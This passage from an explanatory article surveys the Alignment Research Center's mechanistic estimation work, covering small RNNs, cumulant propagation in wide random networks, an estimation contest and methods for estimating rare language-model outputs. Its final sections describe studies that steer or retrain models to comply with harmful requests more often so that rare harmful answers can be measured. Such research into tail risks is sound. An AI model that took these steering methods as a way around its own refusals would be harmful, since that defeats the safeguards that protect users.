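This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision. Computing the two coefficients more precisely would give the accuracy to within rounding error. Nothing about a network this small is left unexplained, so estimating its accuracy is equivalent to proving it.

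ARC counts the surprise in bits. Checking the signs of all ten weights takes 10 bits, checking whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value takes 4, and checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions takes another 4. The two near-equalities add 11 bits each, because two unrelated numbers would agree this closely only about once in 2¹¹ times. These total 40 bits and leave almost nothing to explain.

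Four of these bits look redundant. The formulas show that the comparison in each outer region depends only on whether one weight in A exceeds 1 in absolute value, which ARC has already checked. Lowering the total to 36 would not change the verdict, because the number it is compared with is much less precise. ARC considers it plausible that training used about 40 bits to select this network, since it probably had to tune the close comparisons, but gives no measurement. Forty bits would mean that about one random network in a trillion is as good.

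### Why checking region by region fails with depth

This analysis was close to brute force. ARC did some work to reduce the number of checks, then looked at the regions one by one. It would not accept the same procedure as an explanation of a much deeper network, which for an RNN means one run on a much longer sequence.

There are at most 2 · 2^(d(n − 1)) regions. The sign of x₀ alone determines which neurons are on at the first step, so that step has at most two patterns. At each of the n − 1 later steps, each of the d neurons may be on or off.

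| Parameters | Neurons | Inputs | Accuracy | Most possible on/off combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 8 |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 512 |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | about 4 × 10⁴³ |

Not all of the possible regions occur. The smallest network has six out of a possible eight, and the largest probably has far fewer than its limit of about 10⁴³. But the explanation fails with far fewer checks than that. At 32 bits per weight, the largest network's 432 weights hold 13,824 bits, and training cannot have used more bits than that to select them. An explanation that checks 14,000 regions at one bit each therefore contains more surprise than the network it is supposed to explain.

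The number of regions also makes the method uncompetitive with sampling. One run of the 432-parameter network takes just under 3,000 multiplications, and a hundred runs estimate its accuracy with a typical error of 2.1 percentage points, however many regions there are.

### Thirty-two parameters

The network with four neurons and three inputs is already too deep for ARC to accept a pure region-by-region explanation. George Robinson and Jacob Hilton, who wrote up the analysis, used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. A symmetry reduces both computation and surprise. For example, the hand-built network for two inputs has an exact symmetry in which reversing the signs of both inputs makes its two neurons swap roles, so anything checked for positive x₀ also holds for negative x₀.

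The trained network's symmetries are only approximate, as in the group-multiplication networks. A proof has to bound how far the network is from exact symmetry, but an estimate can assume exact symmetry if some error is acceptable.

For the 32-parameter network, Hilton produced two estimates, which rely on different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. Their squared error, averaged over noisy copies of the network, was about the same as sampling's, so the huge advantage over sampling seen with 10 parameters was gone. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of that than for the 10-parameter one.

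### 432 parameters

For the network with 16 neurons and ten inputs, ARC looked for neurons whose role it could name. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turn out to form a small circuit that receives almost nothing from the other neurons. With weights rounded to whole numbers, their rules are

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(input − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

The sum of the two neurons is the largest input so far, or zero if no input has been positive. For the inputs 1, 3 and 2 they go through these values:

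| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it.

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest input. Neuron 6 does the same with a maximum that leaves out the second-to-last input, and neuron 1 with one that leaves out the third-to-last. These leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task because leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest value.

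ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 99% accuracy. This network does not explain the trained one, although the two share some parts and solve the same task. The hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained network cannot contain a copy of it. ARC also found no counterpart in the hand-built network for most of the trained neurons. Eleven of the 16 are outside the part that ARC worked out, and most of those are densely connected to each other.

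The hand-built network's accuracy also differs from the trained network's. If we used its 99% to estimate the trained network's accuracy, we would be off by 3.7 percentage points, which is the typical error of an estimate from about 33 random runs. We want to explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time and wrong the other 4.7%, and we can't learn that from a network that makes different mistakes. The hand-built networks for two and three inputs, with accuracies of 100% and 99.99%, have the same limitation. They show that the architecture can do the task and suggest what to look for.

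Rounding the weights is also a problem. ARC's descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and the errors grow for neurons that build on other neurons. These errors matter even for an estimate if they cause many of the network's mistakes.

### The challenge and the attempts so far

After its failure, ARC publicly challenged others to design a method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network mechanistically and matches sampling in squared error for the same computation. This is a small instance of the matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate with suitable advice can always do at least as well as sampling. A single estimate could be close by luck, so the method has to work on average over noisy copies of the network. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds would be better, though this takes more computation. The noise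 has to change the accuracy a lot so that a constant guess of 95% doesn't succeed.

A mechanistic method has to match the accuracy of random sampling at every amount of computation, which is harder than it may seem. A single random run can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%, yet its typical error is just 21 percentage points. With 10,000 runs, which take about 29 million multiplications, the typical error falls to 0.2 points.

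Two readers took up the challenge in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. These neurons' activity is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest inputs so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This formula explains 99.2% of the variation, though nearer 95% for some subsets of the data. The commenter pointed out that it leaves ten neurons unexamined and doesn't explain how the network tracks the second-largest input's position.

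Martin Keane proposed that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the steps go by, and that the output weights convert its angle into a position. In this account, a shift about a quarter of the size encodes whether the largest input came before or after the second-largest. Keane also found that the same neurons tend to stay on after a large input, so one can multiply the remaining steps into a single matrix for each pair of positions instead of going through all the regions. If the largest input comes first, three directions in this matrix account for 94–98% of the variation in the logits.

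Another commenter asked Keane to turn the argument into an estimate of the accuracy, and to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with the matrices and an analysis of how they stretch the hidden state, but gave no estimate. Neither attempt has a score on ARC's test, because neither produced a number whose squared error could be measured.

When Keane set every input except the largest two to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The mistakes on ordinary sequences therefore come from the other eight inputs, which the clock-hand account mostly leaves out. An estimate based only on the two largest inputs would be 100%, which is 4.7 points too high and about as accurate as an estimate from 20 random runs. A better estimate would require working out how often the smaller inputs push the hand to the wrong position, which may be feasible if their effects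 are small and nearly independent.

ARC's own recent successes involve objects other than trained networks. In December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported several estimators that do strictly better than sampling for random logical formulas, random tensors (arrays of numbers) and chains of linear operations.

### What failure at 432 parameters means

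ARC argues that because language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, fully understanding a language model practically requires fully understanding these small networks first. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive. The 432-parameter network has fewer neurons than the tidy solution needs, which may have forced it to use each neuron for several purposes, and a larger network has room to do the same job more cleanly. But a language model also uses the same neurons for a vast number of other tasks, which probably doesn't make it easier to explain.

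In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director considers less than 50% likely. The 432-parameter network bears mainly on the second bet. Gradient descent found the network automatically, while several people have worked on it by hand without producing a competitive estimate. Their failure is only weak evidence against the bet, because the bet is that gradient descent could also find explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search.

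ARC regards the hand analysis as a warm-up. It expects that an adequate estimate for this network would have to combine named features, like the running maxima, with region checks shortened by symmetry, and that an algorithm would have to do most of the analysis. A person might not be able to read the result. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the labour of ARC's researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

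## Wide networks with random weights, where analysis can beat sampling

ARC has a competitive estimate for networks with hundreds of thousands of random weights, but not for its recurrent network with 432 trained weights. Random weights haven't been trained for a purpose, so they contain no special structure that an explanation would have to point out. If the layers are also wide, each neuron adds up many small and nearly unrelated contributions, and their combined effect is easy to predict. One can then calculate the network's average output from its weights with less computation than sampling would take.

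### The matching sampling principle

The conjecture behind this work comes from Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). In its first version, every network architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation that is not much longer than the list of weights. Given the weights, the explanation and a tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three requirements:

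1. It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. It is mechanistic, so it does not generalise from sampled inputs.

Sampling meets the first two on average. With ε = 0.01, it takes 10,000 runs and has a typical error of one hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

This version has a loophole. A network has only one true average, so the explanation could contain that number. The estimator would then copy it and have no error, even if no one understood the network.

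To close the loophole, ARC gives the network a second input, the context c. The explanation has to be ready before c is drawn at random. The estimator must then predict the network's average output for that c, and it is judged only by its average error over all contexts. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages to predict. An explanation of reasonable length can't list them all, so it has to contain something that helps predict all of them.

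ARC asks the estimator only to match sampling, not beat it, because some facts have no explanation. Suppose a circuit depends on just 10 of its input bits and outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation could identify which bits matter, but the 49% is an accident, and the estimator has to run the combinations to find it. If it has time for only 512 runs, it can check half the combinations and assume an even split for the rest, which is only slightly better than sampling.

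Analysis can have an enormous advantage over sampling when there is structure. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate that directly, but about three million are enough to estimate the conditions separately. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

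The estimator does not have to check the explanation, so a false explanation can produce a wrong estimate without warning. ARC accepts this because it ultimately wants a second program to write the explanation during training, in about the time training takes. The accuracy requirement would then apply on average over the randomness in training.

For a network with random weights, the weights themselves serve as the context and the explanation can be empty, so random networks are the natural place to start.

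### Carrying cumulants through the layers

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC published an estimator for this case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Each layer has n neurons and no biases, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The weights are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n, as in the random networks whose interval bounds reached about 7 billion by the tenth layer.

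The task is to find each output's average over all inputs for one particular network. Averaging over all possible weights as well would give zero for every output, by symmetry, regardless of that network's own averages.

Wu and colleagues use a version of the cumulant propagation that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they describe how a distribution differs from a normal one. The calculation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them at every step, without running the network on any input.

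Multiplication by a weight matrix W is easy. If the neurons have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, then the sums entering the next layer have

means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ

exactly. For a cumulant of order three, one multiplies by W three times, once for each of the three neurons involved.

The ReLU is harder, but one can work out a single neuron by hand. Let its input z be standard normal. Half the time the output is zero, and otherwise it is z, so

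mean = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The average of z² is 1, and the ReLU keeps the positive half of the values, so the average squared output is 1/2. This gives

variance = 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341

The third cumulant is about 0.326, so the output is clearly not normal. But each neuron in the next layer adds up n such outputs with small random weights, and a sum of many small, nearly independent terms is almost normal again. The higher cumulants therefore matter less as the network gets wider.

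The calculation therefore stops at some maximum order K. K = 1 includes only the means, K = 2 adds the covariances, and K = 3 adds a term for every group of three neurons. At width 256, there are 256³, or about 17 million, ordered groups of three and 4.3 billion ordered groups of four.

### A neuron paired with itself

Wu and colleagues calculate the effect of a ReLU on the cumulants by expanding it in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to normal distributions. For two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, the covariance of the two ReLU outputs is

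ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

Two different neurons in the first layer of such a network typically have a correlation of about 1/√n in size, or 0.06 at width 256. The first term is then about 0.0156 and the second 0.0003. Keeping only the first term introduces an error of about 2%, which shrinks as the network gets wider.

The same formula covers a neuron paired with itself, where ρ = 1 and the covariance is the variance. The first term then gives 0.25, but the true variance is 0.341. The first term omits more than a quarter of the variance no matter how wide the network is, because the powers of 1 don't shrink and so the later terms still matter.

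The remedy is to calculate each neuron's own variance directly, as in the hand calculation, and to use the shortened series only for pairs of different neurons. At higher orders, the same problem affects every cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. Wu and colleagues handle this by expanding powers of the ReLU, such as its square, as well as the ReLU itself. If K is odd, they also carry one number that summarises the next order, which for K = 1 is the layer's average variance.

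These adjustments are essential. When Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm without them, its error stopped falling as the networks got wider, which their analysis had predicted. ARC says it found the adjustments only after making sampling the standard to beat.

### When the calculation is cheaper than sampling

For K = 2, updating the covariances takes about n³ multiplications per layer, roughly as many as n runs of the network. The squared error of an average over n runs is proportional to 1/n, while the squared error of the calculation is proportional to 1/n². For roughly the same number of multiplications, the calculation's squared error is therefore smaller by a factor of about n. In general, the calculation's squared error falls as 1/nᴷ, so a higher K gives a more accurate estimate if the network is wide enough.

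Wu and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm matches sampling, up to a constant factor, at every tolerance down to any fixed power of 1/n. They also prove that a second version, which stores the cumulants of order three and above more compactly, is faster than sampling by a factor of n when the target squared error ε² is about 1/n² or smaller. It takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

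Both theorems require independent normal weights, a fixed number of layers and a polynomial activation function. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to cover it. The theorems also describe what happens as n grows without limit, with unspecified constants, so they don't establish how wide a network has to be before the calculation beats sampling.

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths up to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They drew the weights five times and measured the true averages with 17 billion samples. At width 256, the better versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, these versions did worse than sampling at K = 4, the highest order tried. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws,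 improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. If so, going from 4 to 8 layers would multiply the squared error at K = 4 by 16, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

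All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

### Rare events and training without samples

The advantage over sampling is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They ran the algorithm with K = 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network.

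With N = 5,695 runs, sampling is nearly useless for probabilities far below 1/N. If the true probability is p, the average of N runs has a squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero has a squared error of p². Guessing zero is therefore better when p is below 1/N. The algorithm still had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat every other method tested until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower than 1/N. These were random networks with four layers, and rare outputs of trained language models are a harder problem.

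One can also use such estimates for training. Ordinary training lowers the loss on sampled examples, so it doesn't teach the network to avoid a disastrous event that never appears in the sample. Wu and colleagues instead adjust the weights to lower a calculated estimate of the average loss, which could reflect such an event even if it never occurs during training.

They tried this on a small problem, training a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent on samples. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. The experiment shows that training without samples is possible, but doesn't test whether it avoids rare disasters.

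### What an average over networks guarantees

The theorems bound the squared error averaged over random draws of the weights. It follows that at most 1 in 100 networks drawn this way can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. But we can't tell from the estimate whether a given network is one of them, so the theorems don't guarantee that the estimate is accurate for any single network.

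Sampling is safer in this respect, because its margin of error holds whatever the network's weights are, as long as rare extreme outputs don't dominate the average. The cumulant calculation is more accurate on typical wide random networks, but relying on it means assuming the network is typical.

Means and covariances are usually not enough to describe a trained network. Suppose that X and Y are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of each other, and that Z is their product. Then XYZ is always 1. But any two of the three variables are independent, so all the covariances are zero, and a calculation that follows only means and covariances estimates the average of XYZ as zero because it omits the third cumulant. Such dependencies are weak in a wide random network, but training can create them if they lower the loss. ARC expects that an estimator for trained networks would need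 advice about which higher cumulants to follow.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was confident that others could improve on its algorithms, especially for deep networks, and set up a contest with AIcrowd, which hosts programming competitions. The contest allows any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

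Entrants on AIcrowd submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average output of every neuron. The score is the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget that the program used, and lower is better. In both main phases, that share counts as at least a tenth, so that a very quick but crude program can't win. A program that exceeds the budget is scored as if it had returned zero for every neuron. Entrants could use language models as much as they liked, and several had them do most of the work.

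The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first main phase used networks of the same width but with 32 layers. That phase's budget of 272 billion operations is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

At this depth, the strongest methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Many of them replaced random inputs with a carefully designed set. The entrant skibidi toilet (2026) explains how this works in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output. The input's length therefore contributes only a factor that can be calculated exactly, and the program needs to sample only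 directions. The program uses 66,048 directions, chosen so that any polynomial of degree five or less has exactly the right average over the set.

This reduces the squared error by a factor of about 2.3 compared with the same number of random inputs. The program also uses exact formulas to correct the means in the first layer and the variances in the second, and it saves computation by skipping neurons that rarely switch on. It therefore combines sampling and analysis, but relies mostly on running the network. It is not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it still generalises from the inputs it has tried.

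Several entrants concluded that purely analytic methods fail at 32 layers. Measurements by skibidi toilet let us check this. A single random run has a variance of about 0.042, from which we can calculate how well plain sampling would do with any amount of computation.

| Method | Computation (share of budget) | Squared error | Plain sampling with the same computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulants, K = 2 | 0.8% | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | about 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
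| Cumulants, K = 3 | 304% | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Designed inputs with corrections | 37% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

At K = 2, the calculation is about as good as plain sampling. At K = 3, it uses three times the budget, and its squared error is still more than 30 times that of sampling with the same computation. So "fail" is a fair description of the result at K = 3 but a little harsh for K = 2.

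A second team got similar results. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the entrant jamesrahenry (2026), summarises the team's measurements on 30 networks, which imply that the squared error was about 15 times that of designed inputs at K = 4 and 35 times at K = 3, where the figure for skibidi toilet was 28. The second team also found that the error grew roughly as depth to the power 2.7 at K = 3 and 4.1 at K = 4, close to the powers of 3 and 4 that Wu and colleagues had conjectured.

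The same team made the most progress on a purely analytic method. Instead of storing all the fourth-order cumulants, its program rebuilds them in each layer from at most four patterns in the covariances. This roughly halved the squared error of the full K = 4 calculation with about a two-hundredth of the computation. Its score of 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ was still worse than plain sampling's. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), by another entrant, gives the reference score for sampling as 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. Analysis was more useful as a supplement to designed inputs. The team reduced the squared error of their results by 17.6% when it corrected them with an analytic calculation of the first nine layers.

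But a width of 256 and a depth of 32 is a poor shape for cumulants, because the ratio of depth to width, L/n, governs the error in the conjecture, and here it is 1/8. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. That lowers the ratio to 1/64, the same as in the 4-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100.

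Analysis did recover. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a report on a Phase 2 entry, compares covariance propagation with a moderately improved sampler on 100 networks. The sampler used about three times as much computation and had 2.65 times the squared error, so covariance propagation was about eight times better for equal computation. The best Phase 1 samplers beat plain sampling by a similar factor, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better for networks of this shape.

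The entry itself combined the two, with a weight of 75% on covariance propagation and 25% on sampling. This helps because their errors are almost unrelated. If the squared error of covariance propagation counts as 1, the combination would have

0.75² · 1 + 0.25² · 2.65 ≈ 0.73

with completely unrelated errors. The actual value was 0.75, a reduction of a quarter, even though the sampler was much the worse of the two.

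The organisers decide the prizes by running each team's chosen program again on fresh networks, not by the public scores. One Phase 2 entrant gave 15 November 2026 as the date for announcing the winners. According to jamesrahenry, the final rescoring of Phase 1 removed the two leading entries, whose errors were lower than any published method could explain. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer a separate prize for the entry that most improves the understanding of such estimates, and favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

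### Random products and trained layers

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also tries its approach outside neural networks, on averages of products of many random factors. One example is the share of all directions that lie within 90 degrees of every arrow in a randomly drawn set. For one arrow, the share is 1/2. For two, the presumption of independence gives 1/4, but the true share is 1/3 if the arrows are 60 degrees apart.

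With many arrows, an exact calculation becomes far too long. ARC's method adds one arrow at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information likely to matter most for the remaining arrows. In this example, it keeps a low-degree polynomial. The same idea works for estimating the number of solutions to a random 3-SAT problem. In both cases, the estimates match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. For the permanents of random zero-one matrices, the estimates are further behind sampling.

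These successes suggested that mechanistic estimates might always beat sampling. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite, which takes only a slight, logarithmic speedup. In December 2026, Hilton and colleagues reported that the conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the disproof in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI.

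The original principle, which asks only that analysis match sampling, is still open. Even this weaker version is a bold conjecture. Wu and colleagues point out that it would allow someone to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play.

For trained networks, ARC still plans to start from random weights and update the estimator's advice after each step of training. The advice might describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, though ARC doesn't think this idea works quite as stated.

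The first trained networks ARC has studied have a single, very wide hidden layer with random incoming weights, and training changes only the outgoing weights. Cumulant propagation isn't reliable even for these networks, because training may make some high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the network by a high-degree polynomial and supplies the polynomial's coefficients as advice. The network's average output then depends on an infinite sum of products of these coefficients. By November 2025, ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was looking for a faster method for less extreme cases. It had not yet tested whether the finished algorithm would beat sampling in practice.

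## Rare outputs of small language models, and failures that sampling misses

Mechanistic estimates would be most valuable for failures too rare to appear in testing. In the earlier example of a disaster with three independent one-in-a-million conditions, knowing the structure cut the number of runs from about 10¹⁸, which would take 32 years at a billion runs per second, to about three million. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector, a program that reads a model's output and flags it as catastrophic only if all three conditions hold. A million runs per condition would produce only one case on average, and none 37% of the time, so a careful person would do more, but even thirty million runs are far fewer than 10¹⁸.

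Three million runs are enough only if the three conditions are independent, which the runs themselves can't confirm. Suppose the conditions tend to occur together, and the true probability that all three hold is 10⁻⁸. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is then too low by a factor of ten billion, yet the runs have only a 3% chance of including such a case. The argument for independence has to come from the structure of the model, the detector and the inputs.

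### How often a given token comes out on top

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often real but small language models output a rare target token when the input is random. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. Each model reads a sequence of tokens and outputs whichever of 48,262 possible tokens has the highest logit.

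The inputs came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and Python code tokens that end with a colon. Within each distribution, the tokens are independent. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, and then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. That many random runs have a 0.7% chance of producing a token with a probability of 1 in 10 million.

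Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, a hit on x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose only one input produces the target, and its original probability is 10⁻⁸. If the new distribution raises this to 1/10, a tenth of the runs are hits and each counts as 10⁻⁷, so the average over all runs is 10⁻⁸, which matches the original probability.

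The gradient version of importance sampling finds which tokens at each position tend to raise the target's logit and draws those more often. It samples each position independently, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens match. The random-walk version changes one token at a time and favours inputs with a high target logit, so it can find such combinations.

Unlike importance sampling, Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't have to find inputs that produce the target. Its main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's activations just before the last matrix on 65,536 random inputs. It splits each list of activations into a component along one direction that matters for the target, and a remainder. The split leaves the two parts uncorrelated, and QLD then assumes that they are independent. Any component can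 then be paired with any remainder, so the 65,536 real cases yield 4.3 billion made-up ones. The estimate is the share of these in which the model would output the target.

If both parts contribute equally to whether the model outputs the target token, QLD needs about 1/√p runs to estimate a probability p, while plain sampling needs about 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁸, that means 10,000 runs instead of 100 million. If only one part matters, recombining them saves no runs. A cruder method fits a normal distribution to the target's lead over the other tokens and calculates the probability that this lead is positive. Both methods generalise from sampled activations, so neither would count as mechanistic by ARC's current standard.

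To score an estimate, Wu and Hilton divide the true probability by it and calculate

r − ln r − 1

where r is the ratio. An exact estimate scores 0. One that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The score is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often return. Wu and Hilton therefore first adjusted each method's outputs with a simple formula whose three constants they fitted to the true probabilities, and scored each token with a fit that had left it out.

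| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands for plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and all four methods beat plain sampling on average, though the normal distribution method only barely. The estimates are still rough. A score of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. QLD beat both forms of importance sampling in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish words in the one-layer model. QLD improved with many more samples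 but levelled off before matching importance sampling, so its main problem is that the two parts aren't independent.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless remain interested in methods like QLD, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the event. For example, a hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a particular string of bits, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random immediately gives that string a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

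### A ranking that depends on the scoring

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the adjustment before scoring uses the true probabilities, which are unknown in real applications. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens. They rescored the methods with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

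They also added a method that approaches the rare event in steps. It starts with typical activations, keeps those in which the target comes closest to having the highest score, creates random variations of them that come at least as close, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step. If a tenth are kept each time, nine steps give an estimate of one in a billion.

When the scoring penalized errors in both directions about equally, this method outperformed all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and did about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling's better results in 2024 therefore depended partly on the adjustment. Adjusted scores show how well a method's outputs track the true probabilities. The error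 in the raw outputs matters more to someone who has no true values to compare them with.

The new method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so it may count activations that no real input would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The benchmark is imprecise for very rare tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error of its "true" probability is almost half the probability itself.

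### Rare answers from larger models

Wu and Hilton's models always give the same output for the same input, so only the input is random. Chatbots usually also choose their words with some randomness, and may answer the same question harmlessly thousands of times before giving a harmful answer. Much of the work on larger models holds the question fixed and estimates how often the answer is harmful.

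Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues shift the model's activations so that it complies more often, sample from the altered model, and reweight the answers as in importance sampling. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

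Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further and retrain the weights of the altered model to make the rare event more common. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small and in a model with 2.6 billion weights. When the event was the presence of particular tokens and its probability was below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the retraining. In GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability. However, the altered model may learn only some of the ways the event can happen, in which case most estimates miss the others and come out too low.

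Jones and colleagues use a small set of queries to forecast how likely the worst query in a larger set is to elicit a given behaviour. They first estimate this probability, p, for each test query. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln(−ln p) for the worst of n queries should rise linearly with ln n, so they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

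A line like this can only continue a pattern already visible in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for what it can miss. If a separate kind of failure affects a share ε of queries, the probability that it is absent from m test queries but present among N queries in use is

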